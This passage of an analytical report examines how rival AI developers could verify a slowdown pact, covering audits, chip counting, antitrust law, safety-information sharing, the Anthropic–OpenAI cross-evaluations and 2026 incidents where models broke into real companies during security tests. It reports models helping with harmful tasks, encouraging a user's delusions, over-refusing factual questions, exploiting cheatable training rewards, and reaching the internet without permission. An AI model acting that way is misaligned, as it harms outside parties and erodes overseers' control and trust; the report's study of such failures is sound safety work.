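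Zvi welcomes the projects but thinks they fall well short of Altman's promise. The assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal chat and can talk only to certain people, and none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. They may well find alignment problems, but they cannot tell Anthropic or Google whether OpenAI is keeping to an agreed pace. OpenAI calls this a first phase and plans a longer project with Transluce for early 2027.

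### Audits and tests before release

An auditor compares a company's records and controls with a written standard at set times. This exposes fewer secrets than having an evaluator work on site, but the auditor may see only what the company chooses to present. The signatories of the White House Accord have until 31 December to hire an auditor. How useful the auditors' reports will be to rivals depends on the terms of the audits.

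Earlier outside tests had terms that would not suit an agreement. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 through an online connection over ten business days before its September release, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. METR said its work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold. METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before publishing its work on GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

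Reviewers can do more when they can compare a company's public claims with its private documents, because a company close to a limit will tend to round in its own favor, and only someone with the private figures can notice. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two, and treated a figure above two as plausible. From data in the private report, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

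A model could also pass every agreed test and still behave badly in use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the specific settings researchers test.

Rivals can also test one another's models. Anthropic and OpenAI did this in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed. GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, came too late to be included. Such tests reveal few secrets because they leave out unreleased models, but those are the models that matter most for an agreement on pace.

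### Reports from employees

Employees can notice things that a company hides from inspectors, such as a training run under a misleading name. A single honest engineer could expose the run, so a developer planning to cheat has to limit how many people know about it. That may become easier as AI takes over more of the work, because a run that once needed a hundred engineers might later need ten. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) puts Claude's share of the code merged into Anthropic's systems at more than 80 percent.

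Employees also have to feel safe enough to speak. In October OpenAI fired three employees for violating its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Under the terms of its work at OpenAI, Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

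California's frontier AI law, SB 53, forbids developers to retaliate against safety staff who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible managers. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators, and breaking a private agreement on pace would not in itself violate the law. An engineer who told an evaluator such as METR about a secret training run might therefore have no protection under SB 53. Developers could provide for such reports by writing into their agreement that employees may speak to the evaluators about possible breaches.

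### Counting chips and checking training runs

Frontier training takes many thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which are harder to hide than a change in software. An inspector can compare the available computing time with the recorded uses. Suppose a data center has 100,000 chips, or 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The records show 40 million for customers, 20 million for declared training and 8 million for repairs and idle time. That leaves 4 million chip-hours unaccounted for, enough to run about 5,500 chips all month. A cloud provider or an embedded evaluator could make this comparison, but would also learn how large the developer's next model is and how busy its products are.

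A developer could defeat the count by recording secret training as customer use, or by renting chips elsewhere under another company's name. A chip's location does not reveal who is using it. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei therefore wants the United States to block China's remote access to data centers as well as chip shipments to China.

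Even a perfect count of compute would miss progress from better methods. METR was confident that the acceleration at Anthropic did not come from faster growth in training compute, so a rule that only held compute growth to its old rate might not have affected the acceleration.

Some proposals would let an inspector check a training run without learning how it works. At regular intervals, the developer saves a copy of the model and publishes its fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the copy. Later, the inspector randomly picks some segments of training between consecutive copies and has a sealed computer repeat them. The computer reports only whether the results match. If the run had 1,000 segments and the developer falsified 10 percent of them, repeating 30 would have about a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.9^30) of uncovering the fraud and would take 3 percent of the original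 run's computation.

The method has three weaknesses. First, different chips produce slightly different results, so the inspector has to accept small deviations, and a cheat might hide changes within them. Second, it confirms only that a declared run took place as described. A second run on undeclared chips leaves no fingerprints to check, so inspectors also have to count chips. Third, both sides have to trust the sealed computer, which could be difficult if one of them built it.

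### When cheating pays

Checks do not have to catch every breach to deter cheating. Suppose a developer gains *G* for each month of undetected cheating. Each month, its rivals catch it with probability *p*, in which case it gains nothing that month, loses *L* and has to stop. Another month of cheating is then worth

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*,

which is positive when *p* < *G*/(*G* + *L*).

If *G* is $50 million and *L* is $450 million, cheating is profitable when the monthly chance of detection is below 10 percent. At 5 percent, the developer cheats undetected for 19 months on average, gaining $950 million before losing $450 million, for a net gain of $500 million. At 20 percent, it goes undetected for only four months on average and has a net loss of $250 million.

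Now suppose that rivals need another *D* months to confirm the evidence, and that the developer doesn't know about it and keeps gaining *G* a month. To deter cheating, the loss has to be at least

*L* = *G*((1 − *p*)/*p* + *D*).

With *G* still at $50 million, the required loss in millions of dollars is:

| Monthly chance of detection | No delay | 3 months' delay | 6 months' delay | 12 months' delay |
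|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 950 | 1,100 | 1,250 | 1,550 |
| 10% | 450 | 600 | 750 | 1,050 |
| 20% | 200 | 350 | 500 | 800 |
| 50% | 50 | 200 | 350 | 650 |

With a year's delay, deterring a developer requires a potential loss of $600 million even if detection is certain. An evaluator who can raise the alarm within weeks may therefore deter more than a thorough auditor who reports once a year. Speed matters even more if the secret model accelerates the developer's research. If the monthly gain grows by 5 percent each month, the loss needed at a 10 percent chance of detection and no delay rises from $450 million to about $820 million.

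Several weak checks can together deter cheating. If evaluators, employees and chip records each have a 5 percent chance of exposing a breach in a given month, and these chances are independent, the chance that at least one exposes it is about 14 percent, enough to deter the developer in the first example. But more checks mean more false alarms. If an honest developer faces a 2 percent chance of a false accusation each month, the chance of at least one in a year is about 22 percent. A single false accusation could end an agreement under which everyone starts racing again at the first sign of cheating. With measurements as uncertain as METR's, developers would need a way to investigate an accusation before they respond.

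The hardest part may be making *L*, the loss to a developer caught cheating, large enough to deter it. Existing agreements impose no fines, so a cheat would mainly lose customers' trust and the benefits of its rivals' restraint. A law that let officials stop a training run would increase *L* considerably. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects in Freedom Bunker's report that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. An evaluator that can only publish a verdict has less power to abuse, but it also deters cheating less.

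### Developers outside the agreement

An agreement doesn't stop developers who never joined, even if all its members keep it. President Trump has cited the risk that China will catch up as a reason for lighter rules. A stronger version of this argument is that coordination is pointless because careful developers would only let careless ones overtake them. Amodei shares part of this concern. In his November essay, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he rejects a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

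His reply is that developers can use the time a lead gives them to work on safety, and a larger lead gives them more time. His estimate of a six to 12 month lead over Chinese models is closer to a maximum, since Freedom Bunker reports that he wrote the lead is rarely larger. He also has a stake in the question, because he runs one of the companies and campaigns for export controls. The estimate still shows how coordination could give developers more time. A company two months ahead of its closest American rival can wait only two months on its own before losing its place, but if the American developers wait together, they may have six months or more before Chinese models catch up.

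If the outsiders keep their present speed, a group with a lead of *T* months that slows to a fraction *s* of that speed loses its lead after *T*/(1 − *s*) months:

| Speed of the group | Lead of 3 months | Lead of 6 months | Lead of 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pause | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Half speed | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Three-quarter speed | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

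A group with a six-month lead gains six months for safety work whether it pauses completely or works at half speed for a year, because a year at half speed produces only six months of progress. The group can choose when to use that time, and should save most of it for when extra safety work reduces the danger most.

The calculation may be too pessimistic, because outsiders learn from the leaders by reading their research and training models on their outputs (distillation). If half of the outsiders' progress comes from such copying and stops when the leaders pause, a six-month lead is enough for a full pause of one year. Amodei wants tighter measures against distillation and better protection of model weights and secret methods, which would make the lead last longer. But a thief who copied the best model's weights could erase the lead in a day.

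Developers outside the agreement who are behind also don't necessarily upset it. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, a developer that is behind always races, while the leader at some point pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. Their model assumes that a laggard adds no danger until it overtakes the leader. This is too optimistic about misuse, since a weaker AI can still help someone build a weapon or break into a computer. Open-weight models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 are a particular problem because anyone can download them and nobody can recall them. They make the lead easier to measure, since the leaders can test them as soon as they are released, but those tests don't cover what their developers haven't yet released.

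A group of developers that wanted more time than its lead over China allows would need China to slow down too. Talks between the American and Chinese governments have produced steps towards a hotline, but no limit on developers that either side could check. Huamani and Chan report Amodei's argument that each side would give up little strategic advantage by accepting a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. But the missile treaties he takes as a model were easier to verify, because inspectors can count missiles and know what they are for. Inspectors could also count the chips in a Chinese data center, but they would need access to its records to tell whether the chips were being used to train a dangerous model or serve customers.

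Fudenberg and Koh cite proposals for harsher enforcement, in which each country threatens to sabotage or destroy its rival's data centers if the rival races ahead. Neither country would need inspectors in the other's companies, but each government would have to judge from intelligence reports whether the other had broken the agreement, so a false alarm could lead to an attack.

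## Whether antitrust law allows developers to coordinate

An agreement on the pace of AI development could be illegal even if it were easy to verify. American antitrust law protects competition between companies, and rivals who agree to develop more slowly are restricting it. The legal risk depends on what the companies do together. Lawyers see little risk in sharing warnings about hackers, but a great deal in agreeing to limit how fast they develop AI.

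### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a federal law from 1890, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court applies the ban only to unreasonable restraints. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes two methods courts use to decide whether a restraint is unreasonable.

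Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning a court condemns them without examining their effects. These include price fixing and bare agreements among competitors to limit output. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The plaintiff first has to show harm. The companies can then point to a benefit, but the plaintiff still wins if a less restrictive agreement would have achieved it.

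Courts are severe on agreements to limit output because they have the same effect as agreements to raise prices. If all the bakers in a town agree to bake a fifth less bread, the price rises even if they never discuss prices. Similarly, if four AI developers agree to release a better model every eight months instead of every four, their subscribers pay the same amount for weaker models. Holland & Knight warns that a court could therefore classify a pacing agreement as a limit on output.

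A good purpose does not make such an agreement legal. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' defense that its ban on competitive bidding prevented shoddy and dangerous work. The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided in favor of competition and an industry could not overrule it. Developers who argued that racing could kill people would be making the engineers' argument with higher stakes. Even under the rule of reason, they would have to show a benefit to competition, such as products that customers can trust, and explain why joint tests without a joint delay would not have been enough.

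How courts would apply these rules to AI is still open, and Lawfare counts coordinated pausing among the hard cases. In 1984 the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a cap on televised college football games because teams cannot offer a league without some agreements, but it still struck down the cap. Courts also tolerate ancillary restraints, which are restrictions that a legitimate joint project reasonably needs. For example, two developers that spend a month testing each other's models might agree not to release those models until the month is over, but a promise to halve the speed of all their research would go far beyond what the tests need. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Comments on Revised Competitor Collaboration Guidelines* (2026) recommends ways to clarify this doctrine.

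### From shared warnings to speed limits

The forms of coordination differ in how much each developer still decides for itself:

| Form | What each developer still decides alone | Likely legal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | Everything about its own products | Low risk if the information is technical |
| Joint safety tests | Whether and when to release | Rule of reason, usually lawful |
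| Common standards | How to meet the standard, and how fast | Rule of reason, unless the standard amounts to a boycott |
| Limits on speed | Little about the timing of its progress | Possibly illegal per se |

The first row has a precedent. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, which both enforce the antitrust laws, stated that well-designed exchanges of cyber-threat information were unlikely to break them. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the statement concerned technical details such as attack signatures, not output, costs or strategic plans. A developer can safely warn its rivals about a new way of stealing model weights, as long as it leaves out the affected model's release date.

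A shared standard can receive stricter antitrust treatment if developers agree to be bound by it. Suppose developers publish a common test and each reports how its models did. Customers can compare the results, and every company remains free to release what it likes. If the developers also promise not to release any model that fails, they have agreed to withhold certain products. The Institute for Law & AI's *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* notes that courts usually condemn joint refusals of this type per se, although the Supreme Court has sometimes allowed a rule-of-reason analysis for standards set by professions such as engineering.

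Verifying a speed limit also creates a legal risk, because developers would need figures from their rivals that competitors should not exchange. An evaluator that told developers only whether their rivals had complied would reduce this risk, but the limit itself could still be illegal.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so a developer may slow down alone, even in the hope that others will follow. Under the pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model, each side holds back until it sees the other race. This requires no promise, so developers could in principle do it lawfully by watching one another. Talking about the strategy is riskier, because the FTC can challenge an invitation to collude even if no rival accepts it. A conditional public promise, such as the one by Anthropic that Lawfare quotes, can look like such an invitation.

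### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in the federal court in San Francisco. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down and that this makes their subscriptions less valuable. They want an injunction and treble damages (three times the proven loss).

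*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their case from public statements, without internal documents or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' same-day replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs also trace the coordination back to the employees' July statement.

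The plaintiffs do not claim that the companies invented the danger, and they accept that development may have to slow down for safety. But they call a private pact a "shortcut" that replaces each company's own accountability. CBS News quotes their argument that rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". This is the best part of their case, and it is close to what the Supreme Court told the engineers in 1978.

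The alleged agreement is the weakest part of the claim. Courts do not infer a conspiracy merely because rivals say similar things or act alike. Only Altman's reply to Amodei committed a company to anything, and it promised embedded evaluators, which any company can admit without asking its competitors. The talks that Lehane confirmed seem to have been about cooperation on safety, not a slowdown, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. The request for a waiver is also weak evidence of an agreement, since a cautious company may ask for legal certainty before doing something lawful.

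Harm is also hard to show. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models in November, so subscribers would have to prove that they would have gotten better models without the alleged pact. Anthropic did postpone a training run, but nobody has shown that it did so by agreement. Still, an illegal agreement doesn't have to be in writing, and if the case proceeds, the plaintiffs can demand internal records of the companies' talks.

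So far the reported disputes have been about procedure. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that on 27 October the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempts to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration. The judge refused to let it separate, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026). That ruling did not decide whether the companies agreed to anything or whether any such agreement was illegal.

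A real pact would be much easier to challenge in court than these exchanges of praise. If developers adopted a numerical limit like the one OpenAI proposed in November, plaintiffs would no longer need to piece together an agreement from social media posts. A definite limit, a starting date and regular checks make cheating harder, but they are also evidence of an agreement.

Legal risk can cancel some or all of what developers save by coordinating. In the earlier example of the safety tax, each of two developers saved $150 million by waiting together instead of alone. Suppose that subscribers then sue over the joint delay and prove a loss of $240 million. The tripled damages would be $720 million, or $360 million per developer if split equally. With a 25 percent chance of losing the case, each developer faces an expected cost of $90 million, which leaves $60 million of the saving. If the chance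 of losing is above about 42 percent, the expected cost exceeds the saving. Felstead warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even demonstrably beneficial collaboration.

### The request for an exemption

In his essay, Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The industry's requests seem to have grown since then. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported on 7 October that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

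"Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September, meaning that established companies were trying to keep challengers out. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* adds that he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Department of Justice's antitrust division, was friendlier. He offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern and pointed to the 2014 statement on cyber threats but, like Ferguson, did not offer an exemption.

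The Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026) reports that Álvaro Bedoya, a former FTC commissioner, and Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, agree that current law already lets companies collaborate on safety. The law firm Vinson & Elkins likewise regards joint tests and sharing information about threats as lawful. But it considers the rule of reason a fragile defense for a pact to slow innovation, because an agreement among rivals to produce less is near the core of what antitrust law forbids. These views are compatible, because Bedoya and Kanter are defending collaboration that leaves each company free to set its own pace, and a pact to slow innovation would restrict that freedom.

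Kanter goes further, arguing that AI firms "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products". His argument is reasonable for ordinary defects, since customers can leave and victims can sue. It is less convincing for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, or for a race in which a careful developer loses customers to a careless one.

### Whether coordination protects the leaders

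Smaller competitors and some lawmakers share Ferguson's suspicion. Gomez of Cohere calls the plan the latest attempt by Silicon Valley incumbents to shape regulation. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar worries among lawmakers.

Coordinating on safety could benefit leading developers in several ways. *The "Safety" Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when a competitor's model may reach the market. Large developers can also afford required tests more easily. If testing each model costs $30 million, a developer with $60 billion in yearly revenue spends 0.05 percent of it on each model, while one with $100 million spends 30 percent. Access can be another advantage, as when members of Project Glasswing, a group that Anthropic formed to find security flaws in critical infrastructure,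 received a powerful model that their competitors could not use. The newsletter cites a ProMarket analysis that argues this could violate section 1.

Whether a speed limit protects the leaders depends on how developers write it. If every company may gain at most 10 points a year on a capability index, a challenger 20 points behind can't catch up as long as the leaders gain their full 10. If instead no company may exceed a fixed score until safety research reaches a milestone, the challenger can close the gap while the leaders wait. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a common limit of the second type, so the charge that leaders are shutting out competitors applies less to that proposal than to expensive tests. Standards and tests are easier to defend under section 1 than a speed limit, but they may do more to keep small companies out.

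### Three legal routes

Congress could pass an antitrust exemption. According to Asianet Newsable, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow one for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. The proposal has reportedly become part of the annual defense bill. As described, it would let developers talk more freely but not agree to slow AI development. Only a much broader law could allow that, and Congress could attach conditions, such as an expiry date and official approval of each limit developers agree on.

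The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives partial protection. It guarantees rule-of-reason treatment for joint research and, if the partners notify the government, reduces treble damages to single damages. A joint alignment project might qualify, but an agreement to do less research is hard to present as joint research.

The antitrust agencies could issue guidance faster than Congress could act. The Department of Justice can also say in advance whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. Companies used to rely on guidelines from 2000, under which the agencies generally did not challenge collaborations if the partners' combined market share was 20 percent or less. The Biden administration withdrew those guidelines in December 2024. *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, calls for new safe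 harbors, as does the International Center for Law & Economics. The Mercatus Center wants new guidance to cover safety testing. A threshold based on market share would help small developers more than the leaders, who are the ones that would have to slow down.

Guidance binds only the agency that issues it. Judges may find it persuasive, but consumers like the plaintiffs in Buist could still sue, and a later administration could withdraw it again. Guidance would probably be enough to support threat sharing and joint tests, but not a speed limit.

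A government-run standard would avoid the main antitrust problem because developers would not have to agree with their rivals. For example, a law could require every frontier developer to wait 60 days after a large advance. The rule would also bind developers that would never have joined a pact. Official encouragement alone does not protect companies from antitrust liability. In a 1940 case about oil companies that propped up the price of gasoline, the Supreme Court held that tacit approval by government employees gave no immunity. The White House Accord also gives no immunity, according to The Legal 500, although its signatories have promised to meet and set standards together.

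In November, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, asked a California state court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or deploying new models until safety measures catch up. The suit is based on a state unfair competition law, according to Head Topics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*, a condensed news report. Such an order would slow all five companies without an agreement between them, but a judge would have to decide when safety measures had caught up.

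An American exemption would not protect developers in the European Union, which has its own ban on agreements that restrict competition. El Financiero's *Cuando la seguridad en IA se convierte en un problema de competencia* (2026) reports fears in Europe that a slowdown arranged by American companies would entrench them. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers who agreed to hold back a dangerous technology, rather than one that protects people's health, could appeal to an exception for agreements that bring technical or economic progress. They would have to prove that consumers get a fair share of the benefit and that they could not have achieved it by acting separately.

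## Sharing safety research, test results and incident reports

Antitrust law leaves developers fairly free to exchange safety findings, but they still share less than would benefit them all. The developer that makes a finding bears the whole burden, while every other developer can use the finding.

### Why developers share too little

Suppose a method for detecting deception by AI systems costs $30 million to develop and would save each of five developers $12 million in expected accident losses. The method would save them $60 million in total, but a developer that paid for it alone would lose $18 million. Economists call a published method like this a public good, because one developer can use it without leaving less for the others, and its publisher cannot stop anyone from using it. If the five developers split the cost equally, each pays $6 million and gains $6 million after costs.

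Sometimes a developer has its own reasons to fund a safety method. If the method only prevents accidents, the developer loses little by sharing it and may even benefit, because a disaster at a rival could ruin the developer too. But many safety findings also improve products, since a system that does what its developer intends is more useful. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI trained with human feedback in two rounds, first to be as helpful as possible and then to be harmless. When a tester posed as an opponent of AI, the version from before the second round suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. A rival that learned the technique could use it to make a model more helpful and skip the training for harmlessness.

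Now suppose each of the five developers makes one finding a year that is worth $12 million to each of the others, and sharing it costs the finder $20 million in lost advantage. If all of them share, each gives up $20 million and receives four findings worth $48 million. But a developer that keeps its own finding secret while the others share receives the $48 million and gives up nothing, so each is tempted to do this, as in the prisoner's dilemma. A closed group can expel a member that never contributes, but a developer that publishes its findings openly can't withhold them from rivals that share nothing.

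### What developers can share

How much sharing helps others, and how much it costs the sharer, depends on the type of information. The ratings below are rough judgments:

| Type of information | Benefit to others | What the sharer gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Attack signatures, such as prompts that defeat a model's safeguards | High until attackers change their methods | Very little |
| Incident reports | High for anyone with the same tools or contractors | Little know-how, but some reputation and perhaps legal safety |
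| Test suites | High if nobody trains models to pass them | The work that went into them |
| Failures seen in training | High, since rivals may have the same problem | Details of its training methods |
| Alignment methods | Potentially the highest | Often part of what makes its product better |

Failures seen in training are difficult to share because the information can also help a rival compete. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models, for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. A rival that learned how to find such faults could train better-behaved models, but it would also waste less computing power on tasks that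 teach a model nothing useful.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit founded in 2023, runs a private channel for sharing safety information. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and all of them signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists what the agreement covers:

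- weaknesses in models, such as ways around their safeguards
- threats, including attempts to gain access to models or tamper with them
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in weapons development, cyberattacks or autonomous action.

Members may use what they receive only for safety and security, such as testing models, repairing safeguards or preparing for incidents. The agreement works well for sharing attack signatures, but it does not clearly cover general alignment methods.

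The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) and safety protocols. The Forum has also used their information-sharing agreement to prepare guidance and test data on biology and cybersecurity questions that could be used for good or harm. It claims that the exchange has made members' systems safer, but it hasn't published any examples of the fixes or said how many there were. Felstead found very few public details about how the sharing works.

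Some secrecy is useful, since a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. An online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, adds that a company's lawyers and press officers may let rivals see safety research they would not want made public. But the agreement is voluntary, and secrecy prevents outsiders from knowing whether all six members contribute or some mostly listen.

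The Forum's limited membership also restricts sharing. Neither SpaceXAI nor any Chinese developer was a member in June 2026, when the Forum's director described it to Congress (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The Forum wants to try sharing with frontier developers that aren't members. Some of them may need the help most, but they may also have less to offer in return.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

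*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the 2025 cross-tests mentioned earlier. An AI agent based on Claude, often playing a user with bad intentions, held thousands of long simulated conversations with four OpenAI models and two Anthropic models. Another copy of Claude scored the results, and researchers reviewed some of them by hand.

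GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with plainly harmful tasks, such as planning an attack on a sporting event, and usually a direct request was enough. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's models on most tests. All the models except o3 showed some sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user. In extreme cases, models first urged a user with apparent delusions to seek help, then began to encourage the delusions some turns later.

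OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models were slightly better than o3 at following a developer's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them, but less resistant to jailbreaks. On tests of factual accuracy, they refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions, which avoided many false answers but made them less useful.

These results cannot be used to rank the two companies. OpenAI had developed some of its trick prompts against its own models, which probably made that test easier for Claude. Anthropic could not use tests that require access to a model's private reasoning, and it used one of its own models as the judge. The exercise was better suited to finding blind spots, because, as Bowman and colleagues note, designing such tests involves too many choices for any single team to cover. It is less clear how many blind spots it found, since OpenAI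 reported that it was already working on problems that generally matched the weaknesses Anthropic identified. The models were already on sale, so the tests came too late to influence their release.

### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, models from four developers broke into outsiders' computer systems during security tests. The best-known case, the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, began in a test that OpenAI ran itself. The other break-ins in the table happened in tests by Irregular, a contractor that measures how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The dates come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026) and Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026).

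| Developer and target | Break-in | Discovery by the developer | Public disclosure | Irregular's test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 21 July | No |
| Anthropic: three organizations | From April | Late July | 30 July | Yes |
| Meta: one outside service | May | Late July | 5 August | Yes |
| OpenAI: a separate case | May | Late July | By 7 August | Yes |
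| Google: three company systems | May | Late July | 18 September | Yes |

Some of these dates are approximate. Constantin dates the incidents in Irregular's tests to May as a group, although Anthropic's began in April and Meta gave no date. The late July dates for Meta, Google and OpenAI's separate case mark when Irregular warned its customers. OpenAI must have disclosed its separate case by 7 August, when Martin (2026) named OpenAI among the affected companies in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

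Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. It announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later.

The cases from Irregular's tests had a simpler cause. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers had invented a company as a target, but the name matched a real web domain. The test environment was connected to the internet, and in a handful of runs models attacked the real company. Anthropic's models had been told, falsely, that they had no internet access. In two runs, according to Blaze Media's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026), Claude saw evidence that the company was real but concluded that it must still be part of the exercise.

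Irregular maintains that its customers' disclosures all concern one issue from one test scenario. Constantin agrees that the pattern was largely one supplier's problem, which makes it weaker evidence that four developers independently lost control of their models. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, objects that incidents with the same cause are still separate incidents. For instance, one of Anthropic's models uploaded a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and that upload had nothing to do with the company name.

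The number of faulty tests is also in doubt. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that Anthropic eventually identified four tests in which its models had reached the open internet, all built by the same partner. The number matters because a customer who hears of four faulty tests, rather than one, will check everything the partner built instead of a single test.

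### What earlier warnings could have prevented

The best argument from 2026 for sharing incident reports comes from an incident that nobody reported, because nobody noticed it at the time. If somebody had noticed Anthropic's first break-in in April and warned Irregular's other customers, those customers could have cut the internet connection before their own models used it in May.

Such events are hard to find. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found break-ins in six. A random sample of 5,000 of those runs would have had only about a 20 percent chance of including at least one of the six. If four developers had each read 5,000 runs with the same rate of break-ins and shared their findings, there would have been a nearly 60 percent chance that all four learned of the problem. Sharing therefore makes searching more worthwhile, but it helps only if at least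 some developers search.

OpenAI failed to communicate the warning internally. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what this meant. OpenAI also had software that monitors models' reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. Better use of its own tools would probably have done more to stop that attack than any warning from a rival.

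If OpenAI had warned its rivals in late May, Anthropic might have started its review eight weeks earlier. That would have been too late to prevent the April break-in and perhaps most of those in May, but the victims could have secured their systems sooner. Two of Anthropic's three victims had not noticed the intrusion until Anthropic told them.

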